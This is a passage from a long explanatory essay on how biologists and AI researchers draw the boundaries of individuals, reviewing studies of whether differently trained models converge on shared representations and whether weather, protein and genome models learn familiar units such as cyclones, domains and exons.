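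Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, are more sympathetic to talk of goals but would restrict it to certain levels. They imagine moving something to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could survive and reproduce there. Many cells, most organisms and whole bee colonies pass this test. Genes, tissues and organs mostly fail, because they work only in a particular position within something larger. A heart is useful for pumping blood, but any goal belongs to the animal. Bourrat and Barron admit that the answer depends on which environment you choose.

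In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) accept that detecting agency is "observer-dependent", and say that a goal exists wherever goal-based methods let you predict and control a system well. They look for cases where a small intervention produces a large, organized result, such as a 24-hour treatment that led to a year and a half of leg regrowth. This makes the proposal easier to test, but the best level of description may then depend on what the experimenter wants to control.

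Levin's cognitive boundary also can't show where a person's body ends. Ruth's goals extend 25 years, to the end of the home loan, and include Clara's welfare, but Clara isn't part of Ruth. The other half of his definition, the set of parts that work together, is closer to an ordinary boundary. By that standard, Ruth and Tom may form a larger self while they pay off their loan. Levin would accept this, because he expects most biological systems to contain several selves at once.

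### Do the levels compete?

Clarke thinks biologists need to choose between definitions, because the theory of natural selection requires them to count individuals. Others think several definitions can be correct. Pradeu, a philosopher of biology, separates evolutionary individuals from physiological ones, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* also describes as useful. Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, adds a third kind, the agent, whose parts all work to keep the whole going.

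Mann argues that a beehive is an evolutionary individual and an agent, but that the organism is the bee, because each bee has its own metabolism. She compares the honeybee with the solitary blue-banded bee, whose body works in much the same way. Some definitions don't allow one organism to be part of another. Under those definitions, if the hive is an organism, the honeybee can't be one, though the blue-banded bee still is. It seems odd that an insect could stop being an organism because of its social life. Mann's account avoids this by treating the bee and the hive as individuals of different kinds.

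That seems the better view, but it doesn't fully solve Clarke's problem. Two biologists who want to know which aspen genes will spread are asking the same question, and one way of counting may predict the answer better than another. A forester who wants to know how much shade the grove will cast is asking a different question and can reasonably count trunks. The bee and the hive could also both score well in the information theory of individuality.

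Another kind of competition doesn't depend on definitions. The more freely cells can reproduce at one another's expense, the less a body can function as a unit, as happens in cancer. In a hive, policing limits the workers' reproduction, which makes the colony more of an individual. The balance can shift with conditions. *Contextual organismality* gives the example of microbes that usually compete but cooperate when starving, forming a structure from which some can disperse.

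### Why vertebrates are easy to count

Clarke found that her puppy passed every test for being a biological individual, and that most tests give the same result for complex animals in general. In vertebrates, the properties these tests look for help produce one another.

A vertebrate starts as a single cell, so its cells are closely related and have little to gain from competing. This lets them specialize so much that most can't survive alone. Growth is also easy to tell from reproduction, because a human finger can't grow into a new person the way a piece of aspen root can grow into a new tree. An animal that runs or swims needs a compact body whose parts move together, with nerves to coordinate them and blood to supply them. A large body that lives for years is vulnerable to infection and cancer, so an elaborate immune system is worth the resources it uses.

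People may also have chosen the criteria with animals like themselves in mind, which probably explains some of the agreement. But the criteria measure different things, and their definitions don't require a shared blood supply to have the same boundary as a shared genome. A biologist who had studied only fungi might have no reason to expect the boundaries to match. For example, researchers identified a fungus in Michigan as a single organism covering 15 hectares because its parts were genetically the same, but a critic objected that it was fragmented and had no clear edge.

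Even vertebrates are usually, but not always, easy to count. Clarke specified a puppy with no twin, tumour or transplanted organ, and noted that before birth it would fail the test of separate boundaries. While Ruth was pregnant with Clara, Clara had her own genome but was attached to her mother, got all her oxygen and food from Ruth's blood, and was safe from Ruth's immune system.

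## Whether AI models trained differently converge on the same representation

AI researchers can record every number inside two models while both process the same pictures, whereas biologists can't inspect one another's concepts directly. If models with different designs and training data organized the pictures in the same way, that would be good evidence that different observers find the same structure in the world. Many pairs of models are more alike than chance would predict. Researchers disagree about how extensive the similarity is and whether it comes from the world or from the way people train models.

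### Two ways to compare models

A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, which researchers call its *representation* of that input. You can't compare two models' lists number by number, because the 57th number in one doesn't correspond to the 57th in the other. Researchers instead compare which inputs have similar representations in each model.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* compares two models' representations locally. For each input, you find the k inputs with the closest representations in each model, count how many are in both sets, and divide by k. The score is the average over all inputs and runs from 0 to 1.

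*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs, near or far. You first subtract each model's average representation. For inputs i and j, you then multiply their two lists together, number by number, and add up the results. Call the total K_ij in the first model and L_ij in the second. The score, which also runs from 0 to 1, is:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

Suppose two very simple models represent each of six photographs with a single number:

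| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 10 | 20 |
| Bus | 11 | 21 |
| Oak | 20 | 10 |
| Pine | 21 | 11 |

Every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1. But CKA, which equals the squared correlation when each representation is a single number, is only 0.25, because Model A puts the vehicles between the people and the trees, while Model B puts the trees in the middle.

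Two models can also have a high CKA score but no overlap in nearest neighbours. Suppose one model puts four people at 0, 1, 3 and 4 and four vehicles at 100, 101, 103 and 104, and a second model swaps the middle two in each group. Every item's nearest neighbour changes, so the overlap is 0, but CKA is above 0.99 because both models place the people far from the vehicles.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

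*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences are like two shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either should represent that world in a similar way.

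"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first presents evidence from a comparison of 78 vision models. The models that did well on the most tasks in a standard set of 19 had similar representations, while the weak models' representations varied much more. The paper also reviews experiments in which researchers used a simple adapter to join the early layers of one vision model to the later layers of another, and the combined model still worked.

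The more surprising evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours per item, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. The language models they tested were also far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which might match vision models more closely.

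They suggest three causes of convergence:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models that learn to do more have fewer ways to differ.
- **More capacity.** If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to find something close to it.
- **Simplicity.** Neural networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to get stronger with size.

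The first cause works like adding goals to Harwood's pixel game. Adding goals makes agents agree on larger units only if hidden wires link the pixels.

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would occur in an idealized world. They consider models that learn to tell whether two observations happened close together in time. In the best such model, the similarity of observations a and b is, apart from a constant:

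log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If dogs and leads appear together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4. If every event produces one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, then two pictures appear together exactly as often as the events that produced them, and so do the matching sentences. A model of the pictures and a model of the sentences would therefore have the same table of similarities.

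*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the underlying reality in this account is a probability distribution, which isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. The table of similarities seems a reasonable answer to this objection, at least in the idealized world.

The assumption fails for real sensors, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. The caption "a girl on a beach" fits millions of different pictures. They suggest that how well two models can agree is limited by the information their inputs share, and they found that longer, more detailed captions improved the match. This is close to the view that sensors determine which boundaries appear. They also restrict their argument to systems that do many tasks well, and accept that a protein model and a self-driving car might have little in common.

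### Is the agreement local or global?

Wide models, which use more numbers per item, can get a high CKA by chance. If two models' representations were pure noise with d numbers per item, their CKA on n items would be about d / (n + d). With 1,024 items, that is about 0.2 for models with 256 numbers per item and 0.8 for models with 4,096. Bigger models tend to be wider, so they could seem to converge even if they had nothing in common. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because the overlap expected by chance is k / (n − 1) regardless of width.

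Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. This gives deep models a second advantage, because a model with more layers has more chances to match by luck.

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They shuffled the captions so that each went with the wrong picture, repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and found a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceeded. They then rescaled the real score s:

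corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As ability rose, the models' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern with videos and text.

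Width is also a concern when comparing language models with human brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that larger models generally match brain activity better. But in one of the studies, this advantage shrank or reversed when the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions.

According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the correction can let one noisy layer hide most of the real agreement between two models. Suppose the best match is at a layer that scores 0.5 and would score 0.1 by chance. Corrected on its own, that layer would score 0.44. But if another layer would score 0.45 by chance, searching all the layers of the shuffled data raises the threshold to at least 0.45, and the corrected score drops to 0.09 or less.

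This seems to matter in practice. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models, without comparing any two. When they fixed the layers in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, and then corrected for chance, the trend in CKA kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right. Gröger and colleagues showed that much of the earlier evidence for convergence was unreliable, but this doesn't show that convergence is absent.

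### Agreement also depends on scale

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the neighbour test with much larger sets of items and found that the overlap collapsed if k, the number of neighbours, stayed the same. It concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the test, which measures finer distinctions when the set grows and k doesn't. Among a thousand photographs, the ten nearest to a picture of a spaniel might be other dogs, but among ten million, they might all be spaniels lying on sofas. Two models could both place dogs near each other but disagree about whether a sofa makes two pictures more similar. When k grew in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed nearly the same.

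So the same two models can pass a test of convergence at a coarse scale and fail it at a fine one. This fits the view that boundaries depend on scale better than the view that all models approach a single representation.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that "local" and "global" are the wrong categories because neighbour overlap and CKA differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap compares *which* items are related, while CKA also depends on *how strongly*. To separate these differences, the team connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models had in common. More capable models shared more links, even after correction, but the agreement weakened as the team required the links' lengths to match more closely.

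This is weak evidence of global agreement, because every such tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the tree test mostly repeats the neighbour test with k = 1.

### Untrained models can be more alike

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that versions with random, untrained weights were more similar to one another (average CKA 0.864) than the trained versions were (0.612). If learning about the world makes models similar, the untrained versions should have been less similar than the trained ones.

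Width could explain much of the first figure. By the formula above, pure noise with 4,096 numbers per problem, a common width for models of this size, would give a CKA of about 0.84. But neighbour overlap was also higher in the untrained models than in the trained ones (0.592 compared with 0.435), and chance would give less than 0.01, so the untrained models really are alike. This is plausibly because an untrained language model roughly averages the words in its input, which places problems that share many words close together in any such model.

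The comparison isn't entirely clear, because trained models average between 0.83 and 0.90 when the same paper groups the problems by difficulty. Still, it shows that two models can represent the same texts as similar without having learned anything about what the texts describe. This is a serious problem for comparisons between language models. It is less serious for the match between pictures and captions, because an untrained vision model has no obvious way to detect which captions share words.

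Trained models' representations were also more similar on problems that most models got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. CKA was 0.875 in the earlier layers, before there was any sign of whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently.

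### Translating between models

If two models' representations share enough structure, you should be able to convert one model's into the other's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a system that does this for models that represent texts. It learns without being given both models' representations of the same text, rather like learning to translate between two languages from unrelated books in each.

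In one test, 99% of vec2vec's translations were closer to the correct text's representation than to any other in a batch of 8,192. Translations can have a fairly high average similarity to the correct representations and still fail to identify the right texts. A simpler method, which matches the two sets of points as a whole, had an average similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for vec2vec, but almost never picked out the right text.

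This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because you can use the result. It is also hard to see how it could work if the models shared only small neighbourhoods and not how those neighbourhoods fit together. But all the models learned from human text, so the result doesn't show why they are alike.

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict what will happen next in a simulated environment, such as a maze or a table with a piece of rope on it. Each model combined one of several fixed vision systems with a predictor that learned from the vision system's output. The vision systems had learned to process images in different ways.

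At first, the predictors were usually less similar to each other than the vision systems that supplied their input were. As they learned, they often became more similar to each other, but not to their own vision systems. Learning to predict the same environment therefore seems to have created some similarity that didn't come from the vision systems. Li and colleagues also found that layers from one predictor could be inserted into another with a small adapter, often with little loss of planning ability.

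One model didn't converge with the others. Its vision system was a ResNet, an older design, while the others were all transformers, the design behind most current AI models. It was also the weakest planner overall, and Huh and colleagues predict that weak models differ. But in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based models, and it was still the least similar. This suggests that the design of the vision system mattered as well as competence. All the predictors had the same design and learned from the same environments, so this was a fairly easy test of convergence.

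### The world or the training data?

The critics who describe physics as a patchwork of theories accept that models are converging, but attribute this to similar training data and designs. Vision models learn from photographs people chose to take of things that interest them, with cameras that record the colours people can see. Language models learn from what people write about the same things. A vision model and a language model might both end up with a concept of a car because people photograph and describe cars in consistent ways. Most of the models also have similar designs that favour simple solutions.

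On this account, models are converging on a human-scale view of the world, and models trained on different data could converge on something else. A model that learned only from simulations of quantum physics or folding proteins might not need to represent cars or people. Huh and colleagues concede part of this, noting that researchers often try to make AI systems resemble people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

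There is also some direct evidence that shared data matters. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) divides datasets so that two models' training examples overlap by a controlled amount. Usama and Chang cite it as showing that overlap in data and tasks causes representational similarity. But the paper also describes earlier work in which models became similar without sharing any examples, as long as the examples were of the same kind, such as faces.

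Defenders answer that convergence should appear as models learn from more kinds of data, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, and that nobody expects it from one narrow dataset. They could add that people choose what to photograph but not most of what the photographs contain. For example, when Ruth takes a picture of Clara, she has no say in whether Clara's head moves with the rest of her body.

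The critics reply that even a dataset of everything would only record the world as people have measured it. That is true, but every experiment uses an instrument that somebody built, so if this were enough to dismiss a result, no evidence could ever count in favour of convergence. A better approach is to reduce the human influence on the data and measure how convergence changes.

Suppose researchers attached cameras and radars to randomly chosen points around Ruth and Tom's town, pointed them in random directions, and left them running for a year. One model would learn only from the cameras and another only from the radars. The researchers would then test whether the two models agreed about which moments were similar, and compare them with models that learned from ordinary photographs and captions. They would also need to vary the design:

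| What the two models learn from | Designs | If the world causes agreement | If human choices cause it | If design causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and captions | Same | High | High | High |
| Photographs and captions | Different | High | High | Low |
| Random cameras and radars | Same | High | Low | High |
| Random cameras and radars | Different | High | Low | Low |

The last row matters most because only the first explanation predicts high agreement there. Agreement would count as high only if it were well above the scores for shuffled moments and for untrained copies of the same models. The sensors would also need to capture enough of the same information, unlike the camera and the thermal sensor pointed at Ruth's mug. All three causes probably contribute, and the size of the differences between the rows would show how much each one does.

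None of the studies above fills in the whole table. The world-model studies come closest to varying the design while keeping the environment the same. The one clear failure to converge among those models suggests that the values in the second and fourth rows could be lower than Huh and colleagues would hope.

### The same similarities, different units

Two models can get a perfect similarity score without dividing the world in the same way. Suppose one model represents each family photograph with two numbers, the number of people and the number of pets. A second uses the sum of those numbers and the difference between them, each divided by √2. A picture of three people and one dog is (3, 1) in the first model and about (2.8, 1.4) in the second. The distance between any two photographs is the same in both models, so CKA and neighbour overlap are both 1, but neither number in the second model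 is the number of people. The same problem arose earlier with the gear's temperature and speed.

One way to solve this problem is to assume that only a few concepts apply to any one item. A picture of three people and no pets is (3, 0) in the first model, with one nonzero number, but (2.1, 2.1) in the second, with two. Choosing the description with the fewest nonzero numbers would therefore recover people and pets as the concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes this assumption as more realistic than the one behind ordinary similarity measures, which ignore rotations like the one between these two models.

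In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) applied *sparse autoencoders* to real models. These are small networks that rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Different models usually agreed more closely after this rewriting. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that models share a record of which attributes each object has but give those attributes different weights. That would explain why models agree about which objects are neighbours, since neighbours have many attributes in common, but not about the exact distances between objects.

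This is the best evidence here that models share something like concepts. But an attribute such as "outdoors" or "red" doesn't determine where one object stops and another starts. Most of these tests also compare whole pictures or texts, so two models could both place a photograph of Clara's football match next to photographs of other matches, one because it detects the players and the other because it detects the grass.

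Landau and Keren (2026) make a similar point in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose something inside a model becomes active when the model processes a picture of a dog or of a horse in poor light. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether it represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. Landau and Keren argue that you also have to find out how the rest of the model uses it.

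Usama and Chang found that a simple test for whether one model would answer correctly also worked, to a modest extent, on other models. But when they removed the information the test relied on, only between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers changed, so the models shared this information but hardly used it. A similar experiment could test for the boundary of a person. In each model, researchers would find whatever distinguishes Clara from the pitch and the other players, remove it, and check whether the model's predictions about her got worse.

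## What models of molecules and weather represent

Some AI models learn from the positions of atoms, the sequences of proteins and genomes, or the state of the whole atmosphere, rather than from photographs and captions, which already reflect people's choices about what matters. They make predictions at scales nobody perceives directly. Of today's models, these come closest to a superhuman learner working on molecular data. Researchers have compared dozens of them with one another and searched inside a few for familiar units.

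### Fifty-nine models of matter

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Some take a molecule as a line of text, such as "CCO" for ethanol. Others take the atoms' positions and predict the energy of the whole arrangement. The rest included models that take a protein's sequence or shape, and a few ordinary language models. The team gave different models the same structures and measured how similar the models' representations were, mainly with a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours.

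For small molecules, models that read a line of text and models that read the atoms' positions agreed more closely than the best-matched vision and language models had in earlier work. For proteins, sequence models and shape models agreed nearly twice as closely as the small-molecule models did. The small molecules in the test were all near their most stable shapes, so the text gave almost the same information as the atoms' positions. Two sensors that share most of their information should agree, which makes the small-molecule result less surprising.

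On 1,000 materials, models with smaller errors in predicting energy had representations more similar to that of the most accurate model. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models are learning "a common underlying representation of physical reality".

Shared training data could explain part of this trend. The most accurate model was trained on the collection of materials that the test came from, and any other model trained on that collection would probably be both more accurate and more similar to the most accurate model. But the trend also appears as models with the same design and training data get larger, so shared data can't be the whole explanation.

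Shi and colleagues also point out that nobody has corrected the trend for chance, which can reverse a trend. They suspect that much of the agreement about proteins comes from evolutionary relatedness. The test used 50,000 proteins and looked at the 25 nearest neighbours of each, which could simply be its close relatives. Protein families are real groups, but a model could find them from similar sequences without learning anything about how proteins fold.

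A study by Li and Walsh of the same kind of model reached a different result. According to the review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), they showed that seven models with varied designs could be projected onto a largely common space. But Shi and colleagues point out that Li and Walsh also found almost no overlap in nearest neighbours between two groups of models that Edamadaka's team had found to be strongly aligned. Li and Walsh compared single atoms, while Edamadaka's team averaged over all the atoms in each structure. This difference in scale may partly explain the disagreement, because two models could represent the same materials as similar but differ in which atoms they represent as similar.

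### When models agree because they are missing the same things

Most of the models that start from atomic positions had trained on materials such as crystals. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave them large, complex molecules instead, their energy predictions got much worse, and nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information.

Models can agree because their representations leave out the same information. By measures that compare whole representations, the models agreed more on the unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials, even though their predictions for the molecules were worse. Agreement is therefore evidence of shared knowledge only where the models also predict well.

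The causes of the similarity also differed. On familiar materials, models resembled those with the same training data, even when their designs were different, but on unfamiliar molecules they resembled those with the same design. Each of the two rival explanations for convergence among vision and language models, training data and design, therefore dominates in one setting. The main evidence that the physical world causes convergence is that more accurate models tend to be more alike. However, a model called MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules very well but had little in common with the other good models.

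Edamadaka and colleagues interpret MACE-OFF as having found a narrow solution. This reasoning risks being circular, because they count a model as general only if it both performs well and agrees with other good models. But they also cite a broader chemical test on which a more typical model did substantially better than MACE-OFF. They describe current materials models as "not yet foundational" and think the models need more varied training data.

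### Taking a weather model apart

Similarity scores don't show which units a model uses. To find out, researchers have to examine its representations directly, as they have with GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast uses the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours ago to predict its state six hours from now. It forecasts further ahead by using its own predictions as input.

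GraphCast stores 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the Earth, and hardly any single number corresponds to something recognizable. Researchers have therefore used a sparse autoencoder, as Bangachev and colleagues did, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of 4,096:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

Here h is the original list, b is a list that is the same everywhere, each d is a pattern, or *feature*, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. At any one point, at most 32 of the 4,096 z's can be nonzero. Training adjusts the features until the sums are as close as possible to the original lists, without using any labels for storms or seasons. Afterwards, researchers map where each feature is active and compare the map with things they know about.

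In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found features in the weather model GraphCast that follow the time of day, rainfall patterns, deserts and rainforests. Two features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. If GraphCast represents sea ice, it has inferred a latent variable from its effects on the weather. They caution that they showed only a correlation, and many other conditions at the poles also follow the seasons.

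Other features were active at particular points of GraphCast's own mesh, probably because some points have more long-range connections than others. These features corresponded to nothing in the atmosphere, so an observer's design can create divisions that the world doesn't contain. MacMillan and Ouellette also trained autoencoders on a GraphCast with random weights. The resulting features had daily and seasonal cycles too, because the weather data do, but they mostly marked fixed regions of the globe and matched weather patterns much less well.

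### Where a cyclone ends

A tropical cyclone is a good test of boundaries because it is a distinct, moving thing with no skin. In October 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, compared GraphCast's features with 205 cyclones at 2,115 moments in 2018 and 2019. They took each cyclone's edge to be where its winds fall below 34 knots, and scored how well the area where a feature was active matched the area inside that edge:

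F1 = 2 × overlap / (feature's area + cyclone's area)

A perfect match scores 1. The best feature had a median score of 0.51, and the next best had 0.20. During Hurricane Dorian, the best feature was weak and patchy while the storm was forming, then reached 0.85 near the storm's peak.

A feature can score 0.51 without missing any cyclones. One that was active in exactly the inner third of every cyclone would score 0.5, even though it would disagree with the meteorologists only about where the edge is. The 34-knot line is itself a convention, and winds don't drop suddenly there.

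Liu and colleagues also measured how many features share the information about a cyclone. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total score, the effective number of features is:

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the four count as about 1.9. By this measure, position is spread over about 18 features, the pattern of air pressure over about 60, and intensity over about 700.

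The figure for intensity is probably too high. A feature gets credit if its strength in each storm is closer to the storm's intensity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than zero would be, so a feature that was moderately active in every cyclone could get credit without distinguishing weak storms from strong ones. But even the figure for position shows that GraphCast, at least when analyzed with this autoencoder, has no single "cyclone" unit that contains everything about a storm.

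Those numbers come from one autoencoder. Liu and colleagues trained four more on the same layer of GraphCast and looked at the four best position features from each. The features differed, and the best score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. The general arrangement recurred, with several features sharing the information about position and fewer of them also matching the pattern of air pressure. This is a weaker result than finding the same features five times. Shi and colleagues describe similar results elsewhere, where autoencoders with different random starting points share only some of their features. The size of the dictionary may also affect how finely a concept splits, much as the resolution setting does for modularity, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

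From the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers onward, the best position feature matched where the cyclone would be in six hours better than where it was at the time. This suits GraphCast's task of predicting the weather six hours ahead.

### Making a hurricane stronger

A match between a feature and a cyclone doesn't prove that GraphCast uses the feature. The feature might, for example, only detect rotating air at certain latitudes. MacMillan and Ouellette tested whether GraphCast uses one such feature by changing it during a forecast. They chose the feature in their autoencoder that best identified cyclones, with an F1 of 0.48. The best single number from GraphCast's original lists scored 0.01.

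They then ran ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021, and multiplied the feature's strength at every step by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The higher the factor, the stronger the storm. At 1.5, the hurricane grew out of control in a way no real storm could. At the other settings, it kept to roughly the same path and died out over land. Other cyclones responded in the same way.

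After moderate changes to the feature, wind speed and air pressure around the eye also stayed in the balance that physics requires. This suggests that the feature represents more than wind, although MacMillan and Ouellette note that later layers may have corrected the forecast after the change.

This is the best evidence so far that a model trained only to predict physical quantities relies on a unit people already had a name for. Changing one of the model's 4,096 features altered the whole development of a storm, whereas language models' answers hardly changed when Usama and Chang removed information that several of the models shared.

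### Domains, exons and dormant viruses

Biologists have catalogued far more units in proteins than meteorologists have in the weather. One kind is the *domain*, a stretch of a protein that usually folds into a compact shape of its own and often appears in many different proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) looked for such units in ESM-2, a model that learns by filling in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They compared its features with 433 domains, binding sites and other units from the expert-curated database Swiss-Prot. They counted a match when F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

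*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later ran a similar test on a version of ESM-2 almost 400 times as large:

| What the researchers examined | Known units with a match |
|---|---|
| Small model, single neurons | 15 of 433 |
| Small model, Simon and Zou's autoencoders | Up to 143 of 433 |
| Small model with shuffled weights | 0 of 433 |
| Small model, the later study's autoencoders | 72 or 95 of 476 |
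| Large model, the later study's autoencoders | 233 of 476 |

The shuffled model shows that the matches come from what ESM-2 learned. Its features could still pick out single types of amino acid, which are present in the input, but none of the larger units. The large model found 76% of the domains, compared with at most 28% for the small one, and many more units overall. So greater ability brought ESM-2 closer to the biologists' catalogue. The exact counts depend on the method, though, since two sets of autoencoders gave quite different totals for the same small model.

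A match in these tests shows that a feature detects a domain, but not that it marks where the domain begins and ends. One of Simon and Zou's features was active at just two positions in each domain of a certain kind, and those domains are hundreds of amino acids long. The feature found about 1% of the domains' amino acids, but Simon and Zou counted domains instead, and it found 100% of those. Counting domains is a reasonable way to test whether ESM-2 recognizes them. *RumiFold* (2026), which examines a newer protein model, also reports that most of its labelled features detect a family or domain from a few positions in each member.

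Genome models offer better evidence about boundaries. *Exons* are the stretches of a gene that cells keep when they edit its RNA copy, and *introns* are the stretches they cut out. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that a model trained on 9 trillion letters of unlabeled DNA has features for the boundaries between exons and introns. One feature is active on the first letter of an exon after an intron, and another on the last letter before the next intron. The features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

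Another of Evo 2's features marks *prophages*, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. An observer who drew boundaries at membranes would count this DNA as part of the bacterium, while the feature separates it by its viral origin. On LAMBDA, an independent benchmark for finding prophages, the feature identified them clearly in some genomes but was noisy in others. Its average score was 0.64, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The feature, which was learned without labels, did almost as well as a classifier trained for the task on top of Evo 2, which scored 0.68.

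### The features without names

All these studies found familiar units partly because the researchers were looking for them. In Evo 2, researchers searched for features that were more active in stretches of DNA containing a known unit than elsewhere. That method can't discover a unit that nobody has catalogued. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they too started from properties meteorologists had already defined, and suggest starting from the model's features instead.

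Many features have no name. Fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found match Swiss-Prot's units. In *RumiFold*, 13.7% of features received a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found 82,525 active features in Geneformer, a model of which genes are active in single cells. Only 52% of them had a significant link to any entry in five biological databases.

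The remaining features are not all alien concepts. Some are unmatched because the catalogue is incomplete. For example, one of Simon and Zou's features responded strongly to a protein that wasn't labelled as containing a particular short sequence, but a different database confirmed that it did. Other features are probably products of the model's design, as with GraphCast's mesh, or of the autoencoder.

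Many of the unnamed features also seem understandable. Simon and Zou had a language model write descriptions of 1,200 features and then use the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation with the real responses was 0.72, and the predictions were almost as good for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it closely. This fits Wentworth's expectation that people could understand an AI's unfamiliar concepts once they paid attention to them. But the language model was also given the database's information about each protein, so the test may have favoured features related to what biologists had already recorded.

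A fairer approach is to choose features by how much they matter to the model and only then check whether they have names. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) took a similar approach with another single-cell model. Of the features with the most connections to other features, 40% had no biological annotation. The paper warns that researchers who study only annotated features will overemphasize well-known biology. So these models clearly learn some familiar units, but nobody has shown that those units are the most important features.

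### Why persons are missing

None of these models could have found a person. Each of GraphCast's points covers about 12,000 square kilometres on average, so Ruth and Tom's town would easily fit inside one. Nothing Tom does in a day affects the weather enough for GraphCast to detect it.

The molecular models have finer data, but those data can't distinguish one person from another. Evo 2 trained on only one human genome, the standard reference sequence, so it could not learn that people's genomes differ. The Geneformer features came from 2,000 cells of a laboratory line descended from one patient's leukaemia, so the model could not divide those cells by whose body they came from.

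A real test would need cells from many people and a task that rewards the model for working out which cells come from the same person. For example, the model might have to predict the state of one of Tom's liver cells from a sample of his blood. Tom's body would then be a hidden cause linking the two samples, much as sea ice is a hidden influence on the weather. Researchers could look for features that stay the same across all of one person's cells, then change them and see whether the predictions for that person's other cells change too.

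## Accounts, devices and households as units in commercial data

Companies that predict purchases, viewing and loan repayments have data from many millions of people, which the molecular models lacked, but they seldom organize it by person. Their models learn from sequences of events, so someone has to decide before training which events belong in the same sequence. The easiest choice is to group events by an identifier already in each record, such as a card number or a login.

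### What one sequence stands for

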